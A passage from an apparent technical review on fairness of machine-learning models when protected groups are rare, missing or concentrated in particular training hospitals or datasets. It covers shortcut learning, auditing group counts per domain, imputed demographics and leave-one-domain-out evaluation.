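If fairness in Boston poorly predicts fairness elsewhere, developers need another way to choose among trained networks. Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only data from the training site. They first discarded networks whose overall AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM network. For each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, they then compared the network each rule chose with the fairest one available, which they could identify only from the outside data.

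The best rule for selecting a network was to choose the one whose features predicted the patient's group least accurately. This led to smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, an adversarial one that removes group information from the features was also the fairest at new sites.

The reported p-value for the rule, about $10^{-93}$, overstates the evidence. The study's rank test could not produce a value anywhere near that small from 42 results per rule. It was evidently run on the study's 1,000 bootstrap resamples, which are random redraws of the same results. More redraws would make the p-value even smaller without adding data from any new hospital. Developers should treat the rule as a good lead based on five outside collections.

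Removing group information may also be risky for a domain-linked group, because it can erase signs of disease that differ between groups. Yang and colleagues advise against removing group information that matters medically, such as sex in breast cancer.

In the invented example, hospital A supplies 91% of group 2, so a classifier could predict group membership fairly well just by recognizing that hospital's scanner. A high score would therefore not show whether the features describe the patient or the scanner.

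The study provides limited evidence about groups missing from some training domains because each network had a single source domain, which confined every group to one domain. It cannot show whether models perform worse for a group seen at one hospital than for a group seen at three.

### When the hospital reveals the patient's ancestry

Tissue slides from different hospitals can differ because of the patients or because of the equipment. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital images of tumour tissue from many hospitals. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to recognize which hospital a slide came from. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623,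 so most of the signal probably came from how each hospital stains and scans its slides. Standard methods for evening out the colours reduced the AUROC but left it above 0.85.

*Biased data, biased AI* describes a similar result with 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify cancers in this collection, did so with over 86% accuracy, so learning the medical task did not remove information about the institution.

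Hospitals also differ in whom they treat, so Howard and colleagues tested whether networks that seem to detect ancestry from tissue are detecting the hospital instead. They trained networks to predict genetic ancestry using two ways of splitting the data, one that allowed slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, and one that kept all of a hospital's slides in a single set.

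| Cancer | Patients | AUROC, hospitals shared | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 905 | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Lung (squamous cell) | 422 | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Colon and rectum | 483 | 0.883 | 0.795 |

For breast and lung cancer, the networks could no longer detect ancestry at hospitals outside their training data. They had apparently learned which hospitals treat which patients. For colorectal cancer, they kept most of this ability, so colorectal tissue may carry some information about ancestry, or the hospitals may share some other clue.

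The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients (17 of 20) had African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides were more likely to misclassify tissue from the hospital's European-ancestry patients as African ancestry. This would be expected if the networks used signs that a slide came from Chicago to predict African ancestry. The comparison covers 2,206 small image tiles but only three European-ancestry patients.

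The same weakness affected some medical predictions. The researchers tested 58 features of patients and tumours, and keeping training and test hospitals separate lowered the AUROC by an average of 0.069. Networks could predict 56 features when the training and test data shared hospitals, but 20 of these were no longer detectable when the hospitals were separate. Performance mostly held for features that pathologists can see in tissue, such as tumour grade. But the AUROC for predicting whether squamous cell lung cancer would progress within three years fell from 0.589 to 0.485. The shortcut seems to matter most when the tissue contains little information about the feature being predicted.

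A drop like this doesn't always mean the model relied on a shortcut. Howard and colleagues note that a real biological sign could be present at only one hospital, in which case a model trained without that hospital couldn't learn it. This is a particular problem for a domain-linked group. If nearly all of group 2's patients are at hospital A, a model trained without that hospital sees hardly any of them, and it could fail there either because a shortcut stopped working or because it had too few of those patients to learn from.

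Of the studies here, this one comes closest to the situation of group 2 and hospital A, because it has several source hospitals and a group concentrated in one of them. But the researchers observed the concentration and did not create or vary it. Their results support the first step of the shortcut argument, that networks can and do confuse a hospital with its patients. The harm at issue is a higher rate of wrong diagnoses for one ancestry group, and the researchers measured only how well networks recognize ancestry, so their results don't show how many misdiagnoses follow from this confusion.

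### Groups absent from all the training data

A more direct way to study a group's absence is to remove it from the training data. In *RED-Sphere*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect eye disease using retinal images from only White patients, then tested them on Asian and Black patients. They also used only White patients' data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Change is Hard* calls this situation attribute generalization.

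The researchers tested ten network designs on two tasks. The first was to grade age-related macular degeneration in four steps, from normal to late, with 4,873 training images. The second was to detect whether diabetic eye disease threatened the patient's sight, with 4,702 training images. They scored the designs by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found.

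The ordinary networks did very badly. Their average macro-F1 on the two absent groups was 23.5% for macular degeneration and 47.8% for diabetic eye disease. It helps to compare these with a program that never looks at the image. In the macular degeneration data, 92.9% of the Black patients are normal. A program that calls everyone normal has an F1 of

$$\frac{2\times 0.929}{1+0.929}\approx 0.963$$

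for the normal class and zero for the other three, so its macro-F1 is 24.1%. For diabetic eye disease, 92.3% of the Asian patients are in the less serious class, and the same trick earns 48.0%. The networks were therefore about as useful on these measures as a program that gives everybody the good news. Their average AUROC was 0.50 for macular degeneration, which is guessing, and 0.56 for diabetic eye disease. The method that Lin and colleagues propose raised the macro-F1 figures to 24.8% and 50.8%, which is a small improvement on very little.

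The main comparison cannot establish whether leaving out Asian and Black patients caused the failure, because it has no scores for White patients and no network trained on all three groups. Also, 91.4% of the White training data for diabetic eye disease are in the less serious class, so the networks may have learned to classify nearly everyone as healthy, including White patients.

The paper's "cross-race gap" doesn't settle the question either, because it compares only Asian and Black patients. A network that performed equally badly for both groups would have a gap of zero, no matter how well it performed for White patients.

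Children are another group in the chest X-ray data that was entirely absent from training. MIMIC-CXR has no patients under 18, but they account for 21.8% of the images from Hanoi, or nearly 1,400. Yang and colleagues describe age gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, so their figures don't show how well the networks performed on children. Anyone with the trained networks could check, but the result would be hard to interpret because children's chests differ from adults' in ways that would challenge a network even at a hospital it was trained on.

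Unlike group 2, the group in both cases is missing from all of the training data. Total absence may well be the worst case, but these cases don't show how much of the harm remains when one hospital does have the group.

### Groups that are rare in the training data

Tests of fake-face detectors show more clearly what happens to rare groups in new data. These programs judge whether a face in an image is real or computer-altered, so a false positive is a real picture labelled fake. In *FairReL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one dataset, FaceForensics++ (FF++), and tested them on three others. They divided people into six groups by sex and by whether annotators had labelled them Asian, Black or White.

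Black women are the smallest group in FF++, with 1,111 of 75,629 images (1.5%), and Black men are the second smallest, with 1,468 (1.9%). An ordinary detector misclassified real Black women's faces as fake more than three times as often as real White men's faces.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the fakes in held-out FF++ data, and kept that threshold for the other datasets. The last column below shows the widest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

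| Test data for an ordinary detector | Groups with data | AUROC | Widest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ (same dataset as training) | 6 | 0.885 | 12.1 points |
| Celeb-DF | 4 | 0.709 | 16.8 points |
| DFD | 4 | 0.767 | 18.1 points |
| DFDC | 6 | 0.606 | 37.2 points |

The widest gap tripled between FF++ and DFDC, though both datasets include all six groups. Even the fairest detector in the comparison had a gap of 30 points on DFDC.

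The groups with the highest and lowest AUROC were 2.6 points apart on FF++ and 2.2 points apart on DFDC. A developer who compared only these gaps would think that fairness had hardly changed.

The two results are compatible because a group's AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks that group's real and fake faces. If the detector raises the fakeness score of every face in a group by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more of the group's real faces score above the shared threshold and are wrongly flagged as fake. Something similar could happen to group 2 at hospital D if the scanner there shifted one group's scores more than the other's.

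Some groups are also missing or rare in the unseen test sets. Celeb-DF and DFD have no Asian faces, so the fairness gaps measured on them cover only four groups and may be underestimates. Celeb-DF has only 30 images of Black women, real and fake combined, compared with 81,194 of White men, so any error rate for Black women on that dataset is very unreliable.

The size of the gaps also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the same type of network as Lu and colleagues on FF++ and used the same summary of false positives, the sum of each group's distance from the overall rate. Their total for groups defined by sex and race was 36.0, compared with 16.8 for Lu and colleagues. Thresholds, training and the treatment of ambiguous faces could all contribute to the difference, so comparisons within one of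 these papers are much safer than comparisons between them.

Lu and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on whether rarity in training causes unequal errors. They trained the same detector on balanced and on imbalanced data, and found that imbalanced training pushed the groups' average features much further apart. Unlike most of the other studies, this one intervened on the training data. However, it changed the overall balance of groups, not their distribution across sources, and it measured only the distance between features. Greater separation between groups is a plausible first step towards unequal errors, but a detector can separate groups internally without treating them differently.

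In the satellite-image benchmark FMoW-WILDS, a model has to identify how people use a building or a piece of land. The domains are years, and the region where models perform worst is Africa. The benchmark tests whether models keep working as time passes and does not remove a region from selected years, so its results combine the effects of a region's share of the data with those of change over time. A region is not a protected group, although poor maps of a region may well harm the people who live there.

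### When better accuracy comes with wider gaps

The retinal benchmark in *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that stronger general-purpose models will make these problems disappear. It covers ten public datasets from six countries, three diagnostic tasks and 532 combinations of model, dataset, task and method. The models range from image networks to chatbots that accept pictures.

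Models with a higher AUROC tended to have larger gaps between groups in true positive rates and in equalized odds. In tests of six models that link images with text, adding a simple classifier fitted to each dataset raised the AUROC for most models and widened the fairness gap for all of them, compared with using the models without further training.

Part of this pattern may be levelling down, because weak models can look fair when they perform equally badly for every group. Two of the retinal image networks had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, on every dataset, and general image-and-text models without further training averaged only 0.55. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though. Medical chatbots averaged an AUROC of 0.80 and had a better fairness score than the general image networks, which averaged 0.83.

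The benchmark is less informative about rare groups. Only three of the ten datasets, two from Brazil and one from Spain, had the information needed to compare groups, and only by age and sex. Restrepo and colleagues split patients at the median age, so the two age groups are about the same size. Models could perform poorly on a small group of very old patients without much effect on the result.

The fitted classifiers in FOCUS were trained and tested on the same dataset, so their gaps between groups do not show how they would perform at unseen hospitals. The researchers also tested fine-tuned chatbots on other datasets, but they reported changes in overall accuracy and calibration without breaking them down by group. FOCUS therefore does not isolate the effect of overall group imbalance or of a group's absence from particular domains.

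### The missing experiment

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, describe the underrepresentation of some groups or conditions as a common cause of disappointing performance in deployment. The studies in this section fit that view, but they don't separate groups that are rare overall from groups that are concentrated in one hospital, and the two need different remedies. Kaai and colleagues' experiments on object classes don't separate them either.

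A controlled experiment with patient data would need several hospitals that each have many patients from both groups. Suppose four hospitals each had 1,000 group 2 patients, with the same disease rate. Researchers could train one model on 333 group 2 patients from each of three hospitals and another on 999 from just one of them, keeping group 1's training data identical. They would then test both models at the fourth hospital. If the second model caught fewer of group 2's ill patients, sample size could not be the reason, because both models trained on 999 group 2 patients. Repeating the test with each hospital as the sole source of group 2 patients would show whether the result depended on one unusual scanner.

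A third model, whose training data include 333 group 2 patients from one hospital and none from the others, would show what happens when a group is both concentrated and rare, as it often is in practice. Comparing the third model with the second would measure the effect of having fewer patients, and comparing the second with the first would measure the effect of having fewer hospitals.

The main obstacle is a lack of demographic data. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a 2026 review, notes that most studies report only overall performance, and many public datasets lack the information needed to report results by group. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections record race, which is too few to train on multiple sources and test on another. But all six record age and sex, so researchers could use public data to train on three collections, include women in only one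 of those three, and test on the other three.

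## Checking the training data for missing groups

Developers can find which groups are missing from which training domains before they train a model, mostly by counting the examples of each group in each domain. They can't yet predict how much harm a given gap will do.

### Choosing domains and attributes

The developer first decides what separates one domain from another, based mainly on how the target is likely to differ from the sources. Hospital is the obvious choice in the running example, but scanner model, country or year might matter more. If hospital D will use a scanner that some of the sources lack, the developer should count by scanner too.

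Developers next choose which groups to count. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, advise them to identify in advance the groups a system might harm, by consulting the medical literature, clinicians and people who have lived with the condition. Some of these groups will be defined by more than one characteristic, such as young women.

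Attributes such as age have to be divided into bands, and a badly placed band can hide a missing group. MIMIC-CXR has no patients under 18, but a single band for everyone under 40 would still look well populated. This mistake is easy to make with public data. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reviews commonly used collections and reports a shortage of children in them.

### Counting every cell

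The developer then counts the people in each combination of domain, group and class. Counting images instead can mislead, because 200 scans may come from only 40 patients.

Nine of the twelve cells in the running example meet a threshold of 30 patients. The three that fail are all for group 2. Its two cells at hospital C are empty, and its cell for positives at hospital B has five patients.

The figure of 30 is a rule of thumb. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, borrow it from statistics and also cite survey guidance that calls for 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. They ran a test on COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending risk scores for 6,889 people, including 100 Hispanic women. They set aside 20 of these women for testing and trained a simple classifier on 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others, plus everyone in the data who was not a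 Hispanic woman. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the classifier was right about fewer than half of the 20 test women. Its accuracy for them rose as more Hispanic women were added, and the gains slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so it did not reveal the problem.

This is decent evidence that coverage matters but weak evidence for any particular threshold. With 20 test subjects, each person changes the accuracy by five percentage points, and the standard error near 50% accuracy is 11 points. The right threshold also depends on what the cell is used for. If the true positive rate is 80%, testing on 30 ill patients gives a standard error of 7 points, and reducing it to 5 points requires 64 patients. A cell below 30 clearly needs attention, but one above 30 may still be too small.

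A minimum sample size can also exclude a group from the results. To keep estimates stable, Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, leaves any group with fewer than 25 test records out of the fairness measures. If the developer holds out a fifth of hospital B's patients for testing, the test set will include only 20 patients from group 2. Tomar's rule would exclude them, so group 2 could never be the worst-off group in a comparison within that hospital, however poorly the model performed for them. The developer should list the excluded cells next to the results.

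### How many domains a group comes from

Cell counts show where a group is thin but don't summarize how widely it is spread. One summary is the *inverse Simpson index*, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. If $p_d$ is the share of a group's patients who come from domain $d$, the effective number of domains is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_d p_d^2}.$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two random draws from the group come from the same domain. A group split evenly over three hospitals scores 3, and a group confined to one hospital scores 1. For group 2's positives,

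$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(200/205)^2+(5/205)^2}\approx 1.05.$$

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Effective domains | Hospitals with at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, all patients | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Group 1, positives | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 2.24 | 3 |
| Group 2, all patients | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1.20 | 2 |
| Group 2, positives | 200 | 5 | 0 | 1.05 | 1 |

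The spread measure shows why it would be a mistake to collect more group 2 patients from hospital A, where they are easiest to find. A developer who saw only a pooled count might do this, because group 2 makes up 8.4% of the patients and would look like an ordinary minority.

The index does not account for absolute numbers, so a group with one patient at each of three hospitals gets a perfect 3. The score can also be too low. A group with 5,000 positives at one hospital and 250 at another scores 1.10, although 250 may be plenty to learn from. The last column of the table guards against both errors.

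The developer can also test how well hospital and group predict each other, but accuracy is a useless measure of this here. Group 1 is the majority at every hospital, so knowing the hospital doesn't improve on the 91.6% accuracy of guessing "group 1" for everyone. Knowing the group also doesn't improve on the 45.8% accuracy of guessing "hospital A" for everyone.

AUROC does detect the link between hospital and group. If the developer ranks patients by the share of group 2 at their hospital (17% at A, 2% at B and none at C), a random group 2 patient ranks above a random group 1 patient with probability 0.75, counting ties as half. In the other direction, group membership predicts whether a patient comes from hospital A with an AUROC of only 0.58, because most of that hospital's patients belong to group 1. The first figure is more worrying because it measures how well a patient's group can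 be predicted from a recognizable scanner.

### Searching when there are many attributes

Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Splitting the hospital data by sex and four age bands turns 12 cells into 96. Hospital B's five ill patients from group 2 would then be divided among eight cells, so at least three of those cells would be empty. A long list of empty cells is hard to act on, and most of them result from a few larger gaps.

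Asudeh and colleagues look for those larger gaps. They describe a set of people with a *pattern*, which fixes the values of some attributes and marks the rest X, meaning any value. In the hospital example, (C, 2, X) means group 2 patients at hospital C, whether ill or not. A pattern's *coverage* is the number of people who match it, and the pattern is *uncovered* if that number is below the threshold. Replacing one fixed value with X gives a more general pattern, called a *parent*. A *maximal uncovered pattern* is an uncovered pattern whose parents are all covered, so it describes a gap as generally as possible.

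The hospital data have 36 patterns, since there are four options for hospital (A, B, C or X), three for group and three for class. A top-down search with a threshold of 30 goes as follows:

1. The pattern that matches everyone has 13,100 patients, and all seven patterns that fix one attribute pass easily.
2. Of the 16 patterns that fix two attributes, only (C, 2, X) fails, with no patients. Its parents, hospital C and group 2, have 2,000 and 1,100, so it is maximal. The search can skip the two cells inside it.
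3. Of the ten remaining cells, only (B, 2, positive) fails, with five patients. Its three parents have 100, 505 and 205, so it is maximal too.

The three failing cells therefore come down to two gaps, one empty and one thin.

Asudeh and colleagues also give a bottom-up version, which counts individual cells and then adds them together, and a faster search called DeepDiver. DeepDiver follows one path downwards until it reaches an uncovered pattern. For example, it might go from all positives (1,905) to group 2's positives (205) and then to those at hospital C (none). It then searches upwards for a more general gap and finds (C, 2, X), whose parents are both covered. It records that pattern and skips everything above and below it. No method is fast in every case, because the number of maximal patterns can itself grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

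The published method leaves the label out of the search. Here, that would hide the second gap, because hospital B's 100 group 2 patients pass the threshold when ill and healthy patients are counted together. The developer should therefore treat both the label and the domain as attributes in the search.

In the COMPAS data, each value of sex, age, race and marital status met a threshold of only 10 records. There were still 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which specified just two attributes. One was widowed Hispanics, a group with only two people, both repeat offenders. A sample of Airbnb listings with 13 attributes produced several thousand patterns. A subject expert has to review such a list and remove combinations that are impossible, such as pregnant men, or irrelevant to the task.

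### Attributes that hospitals did not record

All of this assumes that every hospital recorded every patient's group in the same way. Often they did not, sometimes because the law restricts collecting such data. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, a review of image collections of people walking, recommends distinguishing between attributes that nobody collected, those that the curators collected but did not release, and those that they left out on purpose. This distinction is useful because a developer may be able to get unreleased data by asking.

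The audit should distinguish empty cells from cells that are unknown because the group attribute wasn't recorded. Suppose 20 of hospital C's 200 positives had no recorded group. If all 20 belonged to group 1, group 2's positives would still come from 1.05 effective domains. If all 20 belonged to group 2, the figure would be 1.25. Reporting this range shows readers that the conclusion holds in either case. If hospital C had recorded nobody's group, the range would be too wide to support a conclusion.

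Instead, researchers often drop records that lack demographic data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, for example, excluded every image that lacked the patient's sex or age, and also those that lacked race in the two collections that record it. This is reasonable if records are incomplete at random. But Alderman and colleagues warn that data from underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete, and *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) points out that optional questions suffer from selection bias. Dropping incomplete records could therefore leave a group with no records in a domain where it had only a few.

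Hospitals may also use different categories. If one hospital records South Asian and East Asian patients separately and another records only "Asian", the developer can merge the categories to get comparable counts, but the merged count may look adequate even when one group is absent. A category such as "other" can hide a missing group in the same way. It is safest to keep the original codes and count patients under both the original and merged categories. Some training methods can use sites that record different attributes, but they don't show which groups are missing.

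Missing labels may harm the choice of a training method less than they harm the audit. Tomar compared five methods on American census data, hid some or all of the race and sex labels during training, and checked whether the recommended method changed. It changed in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. However, Tomar kept the true labels for evaluating and selecting models, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor can audit models without those labels.

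### Guessing the missing attributes

When nobody recorded race, analysts sometimes guess it. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the place where they live. For each group, it takes the share of people with that surname who belong to the group and multiplies it by the share of the whole group that lives in that place:

$$\text{score of a group}=\Pr(\text{group}\mid\text{surname})\times\Pr(\text{place}\mid\text{group}).$$

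Dividing each group's score by the sum of all the scores turns them into probabilities.

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which fails when relatives live near each other.

Guessed group labels can be accurate overall and still make a cell count badly wrong. Suppose a method recognizes 80% of group 2 patients and mislabels 2% of group 1 patients. It labels 96.5% of the 13,100 patients correctly. But at hospital C it assigns 40 group 1 patients to group 2, and 36 of them are healthy. The cell for healthy group 2 patients there then passes the threshold of 30, although it is really empty.

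It also makes differences in performance look smaller. At hospital B the method labels 14 ill patients as group 2, but ten of them belong to group 1. If a model catches 90% of group 1's ill patients and 30% of group 2's, it will seem to catch 73% of the patients labeled group 2, and the gap between the groups will appear to be 17 points instead of 60.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, describe this kind of mixing mathematically and show that it pulls estimated gaps towards the majority's figures. They also compared guessed race with self-reported race in North Carolina data that combined voter records with car insurance prices. Errors in the guesses varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth, and stayed correlated with prices after the researchers controlled for other factors, so an estimated gap could be too large or too small.

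Errors that vary by place are a particular problem for this audit because it compares places. A developer can't measure a method's error rate at hospital A and assume it holds at hospital C. Guessing the group from the scans doesn't solve the problem, because a network may recognize the hospital instead, as happened with Howard and colleagues' tumour slides.

Asking a random sample of patients at each hospital which group they belong to is slower but much more reliable. If 200 patients at hospital C answer and none belongs to group 2, the developer can be 95% confident that the group's share there is below about 1.5%, or 30 of the 2,000 patients. Patients who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, so the developer should also report how many declined.

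### Groups that nobody listed

A count can only cover groups that somebody thought to include. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead groups images by similarity. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a statistical model sorts these lists into clusters. A standard criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra clusters, sets the number of clusters. The researchers then train a model to perform evenly across the clusters, without using demographic labels.

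On 9,948 images of skin lesions, the procedure produced seven clusters, including one with no malignant lesions and another in which 66% were malignant. An ordinary model's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six clusters that had both malignant and non-malignant lesions. However, the clusters matched demographic groups poorly. Their purity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.49 for sex and 0.22 for age. In a second dataset, purity for skin type was 0.10.

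Training on the clusters still helped demographic groups in most of the comparisons. Averaged over three datasets, the best fairness method tested had an AUROC gap of 0.067 between the best-served and worst-served groups when it used clusters, compared with 0.082 when it used demographic labels. The worst-served group's AUROC also rose, from 0.851 to 0.869, so the gap did not narrow just because other groups did worse. With another method, the gap widened from 0.095 to 0.106.

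It is less clear why this works. Masroor and colleagues prove that a demographic group's average loss can't exceed the worst cluster's, but the proof assumes that every demographic group is made up of whole clusters. That assumption fails for sex in the skin data, where each cluster was between 30% and 61% female, so the proof doesn't explain the improvement found in the experiments.

Clustering may thus replace demographic labels in training, at least when the training and test images come from the same dataset, as they did here. Evaluation still requires those labels, and the researchers used them to measure fairness. Clustering also can't reveal an empty cell, because there are no images of the missing people to cluster. If the images come from several hospitals, the clusters might simply group them by scanner.

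Clustering could still be a useful supplement to counting. If a cluster appears at only one hospital, a clinician can look at the images and judge whether they share a type of patient or a type of machine. The same caution applies to using other recorded attributes as stand-ins for protected ones. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained face classifiers this way and reduced bias by sex and age, but they too needed the protected labels to confirm the reduction.

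### Recording the gaps for others

Many developers use data that someone else collected, so they depend on its documentation. The most detailed guidance for health data is STANDING Together, a set of recommendations that Alderman and colleagues published after consulting more than 350 people from 58 countries. It has 18 recommendations for dataset creators and 11 for dataset users. Creators should name any groups known to be missing and explain why, report how often each attribute is recorded as "unknown" or "other", and describe any recoding they did to merge sources. Users should report performance for each group of interest and say so when a lack of data makes this impossible.

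These items cover much of the audit, but none of them requires a table of counts by source, group and class. Without one, the creators of the pooled hospital dataset could report that group 2 makes up 8.4% of the data and has no patients at hospital C, but omit that only five of the group's positive cases come from hospital B. They should therefore add the table. If very small counts may identify patients, the table can show "fewer than 10" instead, which is enough to warn the reader.

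The recommendations are voluntary. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) describes them as best-practice guidance that British and Australian regulators have acknowledged, and notes a lack of tools to implement them. For *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (2026), Heinke, Huang and colleagues split the 18 items for creators into 51 pieces of information and compared them with five existing documentation formats. Healthsheet covers the most, 29 of the 51. The researchers also searched for completed documents, though their search ended in 2024 and could not include companies' internal files. They found 260, of which only 18 described health datasets. Completing their own Healthsheet took more than 15 people over two months, and that effort alone would explain a low number.

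*CroissantMiner* (2026) reports that more than 700,000 datasets carry machine-readable metadata in a format called Croissant, which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires for dataset submissions. *A Policy Profile for Croissant* (2026) lists the current versions as 1.1 for the main format (2026) and 1.0 for its responsible-AI extension (2024). A Croissant file makes a dataset easier to find and load, but it doesn't show that anyone counted the protected groups in the data.

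### What a full table can hide

A cell can have plenty of patients and still misrepresent the group. Hospital A's 200 ill patients from group 2 might all have come through a clinic for advanced cases, so the model would be trained on no early cases from that group. Clinical trials exclude people who don't meet their entry criteria, and large city hospitals treat few patients from remote areas. Counting patients by severity or referral route can reveal some of these gaps if the hospitals recorded that information. The labels may also be less reliable for one group than for another, which counting patients would not reveal.

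The results also depend on where the developer draws the boundaries between domains. If hospital A has two scanners and each examined half of its patients, treating them as separate domains raises the effective number for group 2's positives from 1.05 to 2.10 without adding a patient. The increase is reasonable if the scanners differ as much as two hospitals do, but misleading if they are the same model. Merging hospitals B and C into one domain removes the empty cells at C. Splitting hospital B's data by year into five domains could leave about 20 group 2 patients in each, creating five new gaps that may not matter if the hospital changed little in that time.

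Developers therefore have some freedom to make the table look better or worse. They can limit this freedom by fixing the boundaries before counting and repeating the count under one or two other plausible definitions.

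## Testing the trained model in domains it has not seen

Before deploying a model at hospital D, its developer can use existing data to simulate moving it to a new hospital. In *leave-one-domain-out testing*, the developer trains on all the source domains but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each domain, which takes three rounds for hospitals A, B and C.

Testing on a random split of the pooled patients doesn't show how well the model will do at a new hospital. If the model trains on a random 80% of the 13,100 patients, the other 20% come from the same three hospitals, where every scanner shortcut still works. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. Random splits consistently overestimated how well models would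 do at a new source, even when the training data came from several sources. Leaving out a whole source gave estimates that were about right on average but varied more.

The researchers kept only diagnoses that occurred at least 50 times in each of four or more sources, so the study can't show how well the test works for domain-linked classes. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) also warns that results depend heavily on which domain the developer leaves out. An average over hospitals can therefore hide large differences between them, and the developer should report the result for each hospital separately.

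### A test procedure

1. Fix the domains. Keep all of a patient's scans in one domain, along with any collections that share an origin. Leinonen and colleagues merged databases that came from the same place.
2. Set one domain aside for a final test. It should have enough patients from every group, and nobody should look at its results until everything else is settled.
3. Write down the groups, the measures, the largest acceptable gap and the lowest acceptable rate for any group.
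4. For each remaining domain, train on the others. Choose the settings and the decision threshold with held-out patients from those training domains, then test on the domain left out.
5. Report true and false positive rates for each group at each hospital, with the number of patients and an interval. Write "no data" for empty cells.
6. Retrain on all the remaining domains, fix the threshold on their held-out patients, and run the final test once.

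The developer has to set the threshold on source data because they will have no labelled patients from hospital D when they deploy the model there. If D's scanner shifts one group's scores, adjusting the threshold on D's results could hide the harm.

### When fairness carries over from the source

In half of the chest X-ray comparisons by Yang and colleagues, fairness at the training hospital was a poor guide to fairness elsewhere. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues work out when fairness does carry over. The easiest case is *label shift*, in which the disease becomes more or less common in a group, but its ill patients still look like earlier ill patients and its healthy patients like earlier healthy ones. Each group's true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds before the shift still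 does.

Demographic parity can change even in this easy case. Suppose a model catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy in both groups. Where 20% of patients are ill, it flags 20% of them. If the rate stays at 20% for group 1 but is 10% for group 2 at a new hospital, the model flags 20% and 12.5%, a gap of 7.5 points. For two groups, Chen and colleagues bound the new gap by

$$\text{new gap}\le\text{old gap}+\sum_g B_g\,\big|\text{TPR}_g-\text{FPR}_g\big|,$$

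where $B_g$ is the most that group $g$'s disease rate can change. Here the bound is exact, because $0.10\times(0.80-0.05)=0.075$.

A new scanner breaks the label-shift assumption because it changes how ill patients appear in the data. Chen and colleagues also give bounds for other kinds of shift, which they checked on American census data from different states and years. The bounds were informative in many cases, but for demographic parity between states they were useful only at some thresholds. All of them require a limit on how far each group's data can shift, and a developer who has seen group 2 almost entirely at one hospital has very little data for estimating that limit.

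### Gaps, levels and thresholds

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, a study of models that write reports on medical images, warn that uniformly weak models can show small gaps. They therefore divide average performance by a penalty for the gap:

$$\frac{\text{average performance}}{1+\text{gap}}.$$

This helps, but it can still reward levelling down. A model that detects 90% of ill patients in group 1 and 70% in group 2 scores $0.80/1.20\approx0.67$. A model that detects 68% in both groups scores higher, at 0.68, although it is worse for both.

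Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use a stricter rule, accepting a smaller gap only if overall performance stays within a margin fixed in advance. Several of the setups with the smallest gaps failed this test. In the hospital example, the margin should also apply to each group, because a 10-point fall in group 2's accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.8 points.

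Worst-group accuracy avoids levelling down, but it makes a model look worse than it is when there are many small groups. Suppose ten groups have 20 ill patients each and the model's real true positive rate is 80% in all of them. The chance that at least one group will score 65% or less is about 60%. The developer should therefore report every group's rate with its confidence interval, and require the lowest rate to be good enough.

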